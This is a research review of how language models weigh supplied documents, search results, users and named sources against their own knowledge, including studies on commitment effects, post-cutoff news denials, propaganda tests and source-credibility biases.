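| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After committing, obscure subjects | After committing, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
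| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, every model except Llama almost always followed it, even on famous subjects. When the models had first committed to an answer, four of the five followed the sentence less often, with the largest drop on famous subjects. Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's low figures overstate how often it kept its own answer, because about a quarter of its responses in this condition gave neither answer.

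Reminding the model of its earlier answer had much less effect. When a single user message included "You said" followed by that answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the wrong answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% overall in the two-turn version. However, only the two-turn version included a statement that a new source disagreed. That statement may have made the models less likely to adopt the wrong answer, so commitment may not explain the whole difference.

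Kumaran and colleagues isolated the effect of commitment more cleanly by showing Gemma its first answer in some trials and hiding it in others. When the advice opposed that answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if the first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible. Gemma had the same information about the city in both cases. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence when the adviser's answer was withheld.

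Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a further test, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. A model seems to give a visible answer extra weight unless it can easily see that the answer is wrong. It can't see this when a claim is uncheckable, so it could keep a guess from early in a conversation even after it receives a correct document.

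The difference between famous and obscure subjects is harder to interpret, because Jeripity Venkata tested whether models kept their first answer, whether or not it was correct. Without any supplied text, the models answered 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they abandoned were wrong. In the single-turn version, Llama adopted the planted answer for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups. The main statistical analysis doesn't control for whether the first answer was correct.

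Models may also find absurd answers easier to spot when the subject is famous. Jeripity Venkata drew each wrong answer at random from answers to the same kind of question, and some were impossible. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. A model can reject these sentences without remembering the right answer if it knows roughly when the people lived. It is more likely to know this about famous subjects, so its greater resistance to wrong answers about them could come from judging general plausibility as well as from remembering the specific fact.

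He looked at the 60 cases in which Llama had resisted the sentence alone. In most of them Llama knew the correct answer, and in a minority the planted answer's date made it implausible. When he excluded all 60, the difference between famous and obscure subjects after commitment shrank but remained. This check is strict because it also removes many cases in which Llama remembered the answer. But he didn't rate the plausibility of all the wrong answers, which would have shown how much each kind of knowledge contributes.

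### Confidence and the quality of evidence

A model might adopt a weakly supported claim but report low confidence in it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. They supplied good evidence, evidence with false statements in place of the true ones, evidence from an unrelated question, or an explanation that reached the right answer by guesswork or faulty reasoning. They then asked each model for its answer and the probability that the answer was right.

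On science questions, good evidence raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. False evidence lowered its confidence to 87.5% and its accuracy to 67.5%. On arithmetic, false evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. GPT-3.5 rarely solved these problems unaided, so it had little knowledge to check the false explanation against.

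Explanations based on guesswork also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions, to 88%, although its stated confidence fell slightly to 90.2%. The model evidently took the answer from a text that gave poor reasons for it. Whether this is a fault depends on the setting, because a poorly argued answer may still be right and GPT-4o often recognises a correct answer to a science question. If it did the same on a question outside its knowledge, it would accept wrong guesses as readily as right ones.

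In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave models evidence that always contained the correct answer and varied only how strong it seemed. They compared reputable sources with anonymous posts, detailed accounts with vague ones, recent findings with older ones, and controlled experiments with casual observation. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence seemed stronger, but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers didn't reliably rise, so the result depends on how researchers measure confidence.

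Accuracy also didn't always rise with the apparent strength of the evidence. Models asked to state their confidence were sometimes more accurate when the source was less reputable or the account less detailed. Evidence that looked stronger could therefore make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Every text contained the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also have rejected weak evidence for a wrong answer.

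### Choosing between answers by confidence

If a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, software could use that confidence to choose between the model's own answer and the document's. Wu and colleagues tried this by asking each question with and without the document and keeping the answer whose words had the higher average probability. This favours the document, because models give high probabilities to almost any answer they find in a supplied text. In a second version, the researchers therefore ranked the probability of each answer given without the document against those of other such answers, and did the same for answers given with it. The model's own answer could then win if its probability was unusually high for an answer given without the document and the other answer's was only typical for one given with it.

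The second version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. It cut context bias, the tendency to give up a right answer for a wrong document, from 30.4% to 10.7%. But it raised prior bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer despite a right document, from 2.1% to 8.5%. For Llama 3, prior bias rose from 2.1% to 18.8%. The method is worth using only if wrong documents are common, as they were by design in this test set.

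Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, added a check on how well the retrieved passages support the answer. Their method starts with the model's unaided answer and the answer it gives after reading the passages. It scores each by the average logarithm of the probability of its tokens, and computes two differences:

prior margin = score(retrieved answer | question) − score(unaided answer | question)

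binding margin = gain(retrieved answer) − gain(unaided answer)

An answer's gain is its score given the question and the passages, minus its score given the passages alone. Subtracting the second score removes the advantage a name gets just from appearing often in the passages. The method accepts the retrieved answer if the prior margin plus half the binding margin is greater than −1.5.

Suppose a model is asked who runs Home Depot. Its unaided answer is Decker, and the retrieved answer is Richard McPhail. If the prior margin is −2 and the binding margin is 1.5, the total is −1.25 and the method accepts McPhail. If the model favors Decker more strongly and the prior margin is −3, the total is −2.25 and the method keeps Decker, even if the article about McPhail's appointment is correct.

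On two sets of complex questions, the largest of three small Llama models scored 37.3 without passages, 36.3 with them and 42.6 with *TrustMargin*, on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Always choosing the better of the answers given with and without passages would have scored about 50. The prior margin contributed more to the improvement than the binding margin, but Xu and colleagues found that without the binding margin the method became too cautious when the passages supplied missing facts.

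These methods help much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Its unaided answer is then a guess or an outdated fact, and if both that answer and the document are wrong, choosing between them can't produce the right answer. Low confidence can correctly lead the software to prefer the document to a guess, but it does so whether the document is true or false. High confidence can do harm, as it might with Llama 3's confident wrong answers about news. *TrustMargin*'s prior margin is still of some use as a test of general plausibility, since it would count against a claim that a pop singer is a company's chief executive. The binding margin shows whether the passages support the answer to this question, but a fluent false article can support its answer as well as a true one.

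Kawada and Kellis give a formula that makes the difference clear. Consulting a source raises accuracy if the source is right more often than this:

break-even reliability = (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong text) ÷ (accuracy with right text − accuracy with wrong text)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly without help, 95% when given a correct text and 30% when given a wrong one. Supplying text then improves its accuracy only if the source is right more than 77% of the time. If the model knows nothing about the subject, its accuracy is about zero both without help and with a wrong text. The break-even reliability is then also about zero, so any source that is sometimes right will increase the number of correct answers.

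That calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than giving no answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should follow the source only when the claim is more likely true than false. A model can infer from low confidence in its own answer that it needs outside information or a second source, but how likely this particular report is to be true depends on its plausibility and on whatever is known about its source.

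## True and false reports of events after the training cutoff

A model can deny a real event from after its training cutoff or accept an invented one. Some of the best-known denials came from chatbots that apparently hadn't searched for the news, which is a different fault from reading a report and rejecting it.

### Denials of real events

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet access at first. It insisted that the year was still 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* says it repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.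 All the evidence it had rejected came from a single user, who could have made it up.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, but it still sometimes doubted the results. One user read the visible reasoning it writes before answering and found that it treated news pages from 2026 as satire, simulations or part of a test. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model wrote in its reasoning that reports of a second Trump term were a sign of an alternate reality, but its answer correctly named Pete Hegseth. The user reported that the model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The user picked these examples, so they don't show how common such doubts were.

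The denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture were more serious because the answers themselves were wrong. US forces captured the Venezuelan president on 3 January 2026, and *Wired* asked several chatbots about it within hours. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as replying, "That didn't happen." The search assistant Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

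The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Two days after the capture, journalism researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the error came from the automatic decision about whether to search. Marcus found that the error was gone within hours and thought OpenAI had patched it. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computation on the question and so may have answered from old data.

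Both chatbots rejected the claim in the question, but none of this suggests that either one read news reports of the capture and rejected those too. A stranger's question is weak evidence for such an unlikely event. But a model that hasn't searched also has no evidence that the event didn't happen, so it should have searched or said that it couldn't know.

### Search results that models don't use

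Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested whether models use current information when a search finds it. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, including footballers' clubs, company revenues, warnings on drug labels and deaths. For 223 of these facts, they saved ten search results, including a page with the current information. They gave every model the same results, told it the date, and let it open pages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of seven configurations.

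On open questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, the models gave the current answer 85.8% to 95.4% of the time, not counting abstentions. Searching also helped them judge whether a stated claim was accurate. Without it, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, close to guessing, and searching raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. If models generally rejected reports of changes after their cutoff, searching would have helped much less.

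Most of the outdated answers came from models that had seen only the snippets, the short extracts in the list of results. Across all types of question, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. In August 2026, in a separate run with OpenAI's own web search, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. It had searched once and opened none of the 18 results.

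Snippets can be out of date. Among the sports facts, 72% had at least one snippet with the player's current club and 70% had at least one with the old club. A model that reads only the snippets may therefore rely on an outdated one, even if it accepts that players change clubs. The gap between 6.4% and 1.3% also partly reflects differences between models. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76.0% of its searches and was the least accurate model on open questions, so it contributes heavily to the higher figure.

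Walters and colleagues also ran a test in which the models did not need to open a page. They took 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club, and gave three models either no evidence, the search results, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly endorsed the claims. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
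|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma failed 14 times with the search results, and it opened no page in any of those cases. It made no errors when the page was in the prompt, so its failures came from not reading the page, and the same seems largely true of gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B endorsed eight outdated claims even when the page was in the prompt. It also did far worse with search results than with no evidence, perhaps because old snippets seemed to confirm the claim.

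Some models may lose track of the task while they read. In another test, models had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts about a person or drug. When researchers repeated the full prompt after each page a model opened, models corrected 41 of 157 earlier failures.

### What happens inside the model

Walters and colleagues examined a model's internal processing to find out why it can repeat an outdated answer even when the right page is in its context. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers, and the model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last layer. The researchers used two methods that also turn the numbers at earlier layers into word predictions, which let them see how strongly the predictions at each layer favored an athlete's old and new clubs.

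The researchers gave the same three models a short list of facts that named the old club, then the same list followed by the athlete's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club moved ahead in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it failed, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. When Gemma failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

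In all three models, adding the page raised the new club's score even when the final answer was wrong. Correct and wrong answers differed more in how far the old club's score fell. Measured by one of the two methods, the page lowered the old club's score in Gemma by 21.2 on average when the model updated its answer and by 0.5 when it didn't. The new club's score rose by 19.0 and 5.7, respectively.

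The page therefore somewhat affected the models even when they gave the outdated answer. Giving that answer doesn't mean they judged the page to be false. The old club was also in the supplied list of facts, so the scores can't show whether the models relied on that list or on their training. The researchers only observed the internal numbers. To show that weak suppression of the old club causes the errors, they would have to change those numbers and see whether the answers changed.

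### How often models override the news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of how often chatbots reject news they have found. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports in six languages. All the chatbots could search the web, and the prompts stated the date. Four of them answered more than 90% correctly. With search turned off, the chatbots got 51% to 61% of the questions from the US and Canada service right, compared with 20% for random guessing, so some answers didn't depend on the day's news.

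The chatbots made 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers. In 71.5% of these errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a different article with different details. In 8.2% of them (123 cases, or about 1% of all answers), it overrode the evidence it found with its own reasoning or beliefs. Overriding made up a larger share of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, 21.2%, which fits the doubts in its visible reasoning. But Gemini made few errors overall, so it overrode the evidence in only about 1.3% of its answers.

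Even these figures probably overstate disbelief, because the category includes cases such as replacing an article's rounded border length with the standard figure. The classification is also uncertain, since the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

### False reports of recent events

A model that accepted everything it read could have done well in both of these studies, provided it found the right page. Tests with false stories show whether chatbots can also reject false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, and in July 2026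 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In one story, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the story from the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion, so some responses that didn't count were still partly sceptical. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. The response added in its sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation.

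The chatbots' success probably depended on finding reliable reports that contradicted the false ones. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

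The test also included no surprising true stories, so it shows that chatbots often reject propaganda, but not that they can tell it from real news.

Smaller falsehoods were harder to catch. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about news from the United States and Canada, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked for the percentage of policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, that the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53%, but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform.

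| Model | Flagged the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On ordinary questions, the same four models had scored between 88% and 96%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, treats noticing a false detail and answering correctly as separate abilities. A model can point out the wrong source and still choose the wrong answer, 53%. This may be less harmful than it looks in the table, because the user at least learns that something is wrong with the question.

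The altered questions were probably harder than the propaganda because almost everything in them was true. A search for the Project 2025 figure finds real articles that seem to confirm the question but no published correction, because the mistake exists only in the question. Judging the question by its plausibility didn't help either, because the Heritage Foundation, which produced Project 2025, is a likely source for a figure about it.

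Without a search, a model can sometimes reject false news because it resembles older falsehoods. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to judge 800 AI-written false claims about eight events after its training cutoff, and to say what it based each verdict on. The model reported having no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims about events such as the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, but for 17% of those about the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than the meeting, and general knowledge is enough to reject a claim that it implants microchips in people. These figures rely on the model's own account of its reasons, which may be inaccurate.

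### Explanations for disbelief

The most direct explanation for Gemini's behaviour is that it had the wrong date. If a model assumes it is still 2024, an article from 2026 looks like fiction. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users reported that an earlier Gemini model gave the right date in Google's web app but the wrong one in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One reply explained that the web app has tools for looking up the date. This fits Karpathy's experience with Gemini 3, which accepted the year once it could search.

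Telling a model the date may not fully correct its sense of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the year a model gives when asked directly with the year implied by the verbs it predicts after phrases such as "In 1960 there". The implied year is the first for which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was". When the instructions to a small model stated a year, the model repeated that year in 94.6% of 351 tests, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7%.

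This result is less worrying for recent events than it sounds. The researchers stated years from 1900 to 2250, and the year implied by the verbs stayed between 2019 and 2030. When they stated 2029, the verbs shifted to match, so models may adjust more easily to a gap of a few years. They also didn't test whether a model whose verbs imply the wrong year is more likely to reject news.

The event's improbability better explains the denials of Maduro's capture, since an unlikely claim needs stronger evidence. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model that judged news videos by their content alone was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. It labelled one real video as fake partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date.

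A second model, which could look for outside evidence, tended to treat a lack of reports as proof that an event hadn't happened. Whether that is reasonable depends on the event. If an asteroid had struck the moon, as claimed in one fake video, news organisations everywhere would have reported it, so finding no reports is strong evidence against the claim. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a local accident or something that happened an hour ago.

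Improbability can't explain the dispute over the date, however. People use a model only after its training has ended, often for years, so the current date is likely to be later than its cutoff. Gemini's mistake looks more like a confident false belief, and such beliefs are hard to correct. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models accurate evidence about claims the models had misjudged. Some claims described real events after the models' cutoffs, and others came from fact-checking collections. The models accepted information they lacked or that had been updated more readily than they gave up confident mistakes. When a model had given the same wrong verdict every time on a claim from the fact-checking collections, the evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases.

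Some users suspect that training models to resist manipulation also makes them distrust surprising news. The evidence for this is indirect. Kanaan and colleagues found that adding a warning about misleading notices to Gemini-3.6-Flash's instructions made it handle fewer legitimate notices correctly, but they did not change its training. To test the idea properly, a developer would have to test the same model on the same true reports before and after such training.

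The evidence that models suspect a test comes mainly from Gemini's visible reasoning, which explicitly mentioned tests and simulations. The mistaken date may cause this suspicion. If a model is sure it is 2024, a test is a plausible explanation for an article from 2026, because researchers do show models invented news. Written reasoning also doesn't always show what determined an answer, and in these cases the suspicion rarely stopped Gemini from answering correctly.

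## Named sources, majorities and repetition

Source framing is what the context says about who made a claim and how reliable they are. It can be as short as "according to the company" or include a newspaper's circulation, a speaker's profession or a record of past predictions. When a model can't check a claim, the source is often the best evidence it has apart from the claim's plausibility.

Source framing covers four things that experiments often mix together. Suppose a text names Home Depot's next chief executive. The kind of source is its category, such as government agency, newspaper or social media user. Reputation is what people know or believe about that particular source, such as how many readers it has or how often it is wrong. Fit is whether the source is likely to know about the subject, as a business newspaper would about company appointments but a medical journal wouldn't. The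 number of independent sources is how many learned of the appointment separately, which may be far smaller than the number of websites carrying the story.

A model usually has only the text itself as evidence of where a claim came from. Kawada and Kellis point out that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the attribution. A forged byline may therefore influence the model as much as a real one.

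### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested how the kind of source affects 13 open-weight models. They used the 7,440 pairs of equally plausible claims about invented entities, and they also invented the sources, so that nothing a model had learned about a particular newspaper could affect the results. Newspaper names combined a typical American title, such as "Herald", with a fictional place name. The government agencies suited the subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person. Individuals had common American names, and social media users had random usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505.

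As in the comparisons described earlier, the models chose between two conflicting tables, and the researchers measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each choice. When one table had a source and the other was labelled "No source available", all 13 models shifted towards the table with a source, even when that source was a random username. The label explains part of this shift. When the researchers removed it and also stopped mentioning sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favoured institutions, but less strongly. Naming an individual then had mixed effects.

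When both tables had a source, every model's preferences formed a consistent order. The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models' rankings agreed fairly closely, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

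Two unfamiliar sources that contradict each other give little basis for an answer, but most models seldom abstained even when they could. Without named sources, eight of the 13 models gave abstaining an average probability below 10%. Naming the sources made little difference to most models. Among the exceptions, it lowered the probability of abstaining by about 14 percentage points in Qwen2.5-32B and raised it by about 10 in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

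### Users and documents

In a conversation, the user is also a source, and may disagree with both the document and the model. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies all three influences together in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics, first with no statement and then with a right or wrong statement from a user, a document or both. The wording was the same for both sources, and their order varied.

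They then estimated how much each influence multiplied the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, knowing the answer unaided multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by 10.5 and a correct user by 7.9. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference was usually modest, and the user's influence averaged about 90% of the document's.

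Post-training strengthened the preference for documents. The ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. But when the researchers replaced bare statements of the answer with ones that drew on the details of the question, the average ratio rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on mathematics. The source label evidently matters less when a claim comes with relevant context.

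Most of the models were poor at telling right statements from wrong ones. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct statement 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the question set and the source. When their own answer was right, they kept it against a wrong statement only 31% to 41% of the time.

Li and colleagues improved this by training two models on examples that included both right and wrong statements. After training, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its right answers, up from 18%, but it accepted 65% of correct statements, down from 92%. The questions covered subjects where a model can often find the answer itself, so the training may have taught it to rely more on its own knowledge. That would help little with a claim about an event after its training cutoff.

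### Popularity and reputation

In the experiment with invented sources, all 13 models gave more weight to popular ones. Schuster and colleagues compared newspapers that had a circulation of up to 5,000 with those that had at least 25,000, and social media users who had fewer than 100 followers with those who had at least 1,000. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, they relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

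Personal characteristics had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people, people with academic titles, and newspapers from the same place as the subject. Some studies have found that people consider men more credible, so the models don't simply reproduce human judgements.

Popularity also influenced models more than reliability did when Ashkinaze and colleagues attributed claims to 132 real news sites, although neither had much influence. Across the 13 models, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with a reliability score that combined several existing ratings. Larger and newer models did no better at favouring reliable sites.

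The models knew something about how reliable the sites were, since their reliability ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the combined score. But even when they had to rate a site before answering, the correlation between the combined score and how far they changed their answers was only 0.09. The changes were more closely correlated with the models' own ratings, at 0.46. The models therefore acted on their opinion of a site to some extent, but that opinion was only partly accurate and they didn't apply it consistently.

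These correlations seem to conflict with the clear preferences for invented sources, but the difference may come from the tasks. Schuster and colleagues showed models two equally plausible claims side by side, so a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed one claim at a time, whose figure could be as much as three times the true one, and the model had to recall the site's reputation for itself. Source framing may have the most influence when a model has little else to separate two claims, which is common when it can't check them.

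### Real outlets and brands

When a source is a real organisation, a model also draws on what it learned about that organisation in training. Khan and colleagues showed models news stories with the same content but different named sources, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were better.

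If two stories have the same content, the outlet's name is the only useful information about journalistic standards, so a model that picks the more reputable outlet is answering sensibly and isn't necessarily biased.

A second test used articles whose content differed. For each of 3,855 news events, the researchers asked models to choose one of three articles collected by the website AllSides, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices of the larger models, generally in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names, and right-leaning articles did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. A political skew in the articles a model selects can therefore come partly from a preference for certain outlets. Instructing the models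 not to favour any source did little to change this preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

A model may also fail to recognise an organisation under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. Mistaking an impostor with a similar name for the real organisation could be more harmful, because the impostor might benefit from the organisation's reputation.

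Song and colleagues found that models' preferences for certain websites can outweigh differences in quality between search results. In searches by 12 models, they compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted only cases where the model selected one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time at the median. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

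They then kept the titles and content the same and changed only the source labels. Every model selected items more often when they were labelled as coming from a favoured site. Adding information that the search results had left out reduced this preference, which suggests that models partly use a site's name to guess missing information. Models could use a source's name similarly when they can't check a claim, although choosing a hotel isn't the same as believing a claim.

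### The right speaker for the subject

Models can trust a source more on some subjects than on others, as a sensible reader would. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and in 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

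Fit is harder to judge when nobody can say what would count as expertise. Guan (2026) tested this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* with vague statements designed to be meaningless, including one that described "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". In an earlier study, adults in 24 countries had rated the credibility of such statements on a seven-point scale. In the sample Guan used, the average rating was 4.34 when the speaker was a scientist and 3.69 when the speaker was a spiritual leader.

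Guan gave the statements to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of the human participants, which made 12 comparisons. The spiritual leader was rated higher in ten, and the other two were practically ties. Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's rating fell in all 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.6 points, while the scientist's changed much less, so the scientist was now rated higher in ten.

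The models' ratings depended on whether the speaker's role matched the language. A speaker's expertise is usually worth considering, but it can't make a meaningless statement true. A model might therefore find an invented quotation credible if it uses the right jargon and names the right sort of expert. People made a different mistake by giving the scientist extra credit for a statement outside science. The experiment used only two statements of each type, so it can't show how widely these patterns hold. The models might also have taken "credible" to mean that the speaker would plausibly say such a thing.

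In another of Guan's experiments, the models received real evidence about the speakers. Two people in a fictional village had forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and one had been right 18 times and the other ten. Each then endorsed explanations for events in the village, such as whether a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. The models rated the probability of each explanation from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed the explanation. In the last two columns, the models answered as residents of a village where people believe that spirits exist.

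| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as resident | Spiritual cause, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
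| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

Five of the six models gave weight to a speaker's forecasting record when the speaker endorsed a natural cause, but hardly any when the speaker endorsed a spiritual one. Llama used the record only to judge further forecasts. One possible reason is that the models gave the spiritual explanations a probability of 7% or less before anyone endorsed them, so even a trusted speaker could do little to raise it. When the models answered as residents, they started at 26% to 63%. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained large in both Claude models and GPT-5, shrank in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen. The low starting point therefore seems to explain Qwen's original result. The other four apparently treated accurate river forecasts as poor evidence of knowledge about spirits.

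It is also less clear that success with rivers is good evidence about goat pens. The models may have generalised from forecasting to other natural subjects more than the record justified. They did take the forecaster's method into account. On natural causes, all six gave the better record about 5 to 18 points less weight when the forecaster claimed to receive word from a river spirit than when the forecaster read a marked post in the water, although the record was the same. Two of the models reduced the weight about as much or more for a forecaster who relied on intuition, so they may have been reacting to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

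### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for official sources. They gave one version of a fact to a government agency, the models' favourite kind of source, and the other to social media users, their least favourite. They then presented the social media version in three ways:

- Two different users each had their own table, and the tables were identical.
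- One table named both users in its heading.
- One user's table appeared twice.

With two users and two tables, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points compared with showing each version once. When the same two users shared one table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government version. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points, and all the models again chose the social media version.

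The comparison shows that most of the apparent majority effect came from the repeated text. Under Bayes' rule, nearly the opposite should happen, because seeing the same user's table again adds no evidence, while a second user who learned the fact independently would add some. The small response to a second user isn't clearly wrong, though, because nothing in the prompt showed that the two users were independent.

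Sources still mattered when a table was repeated. Most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared only once, but repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source.

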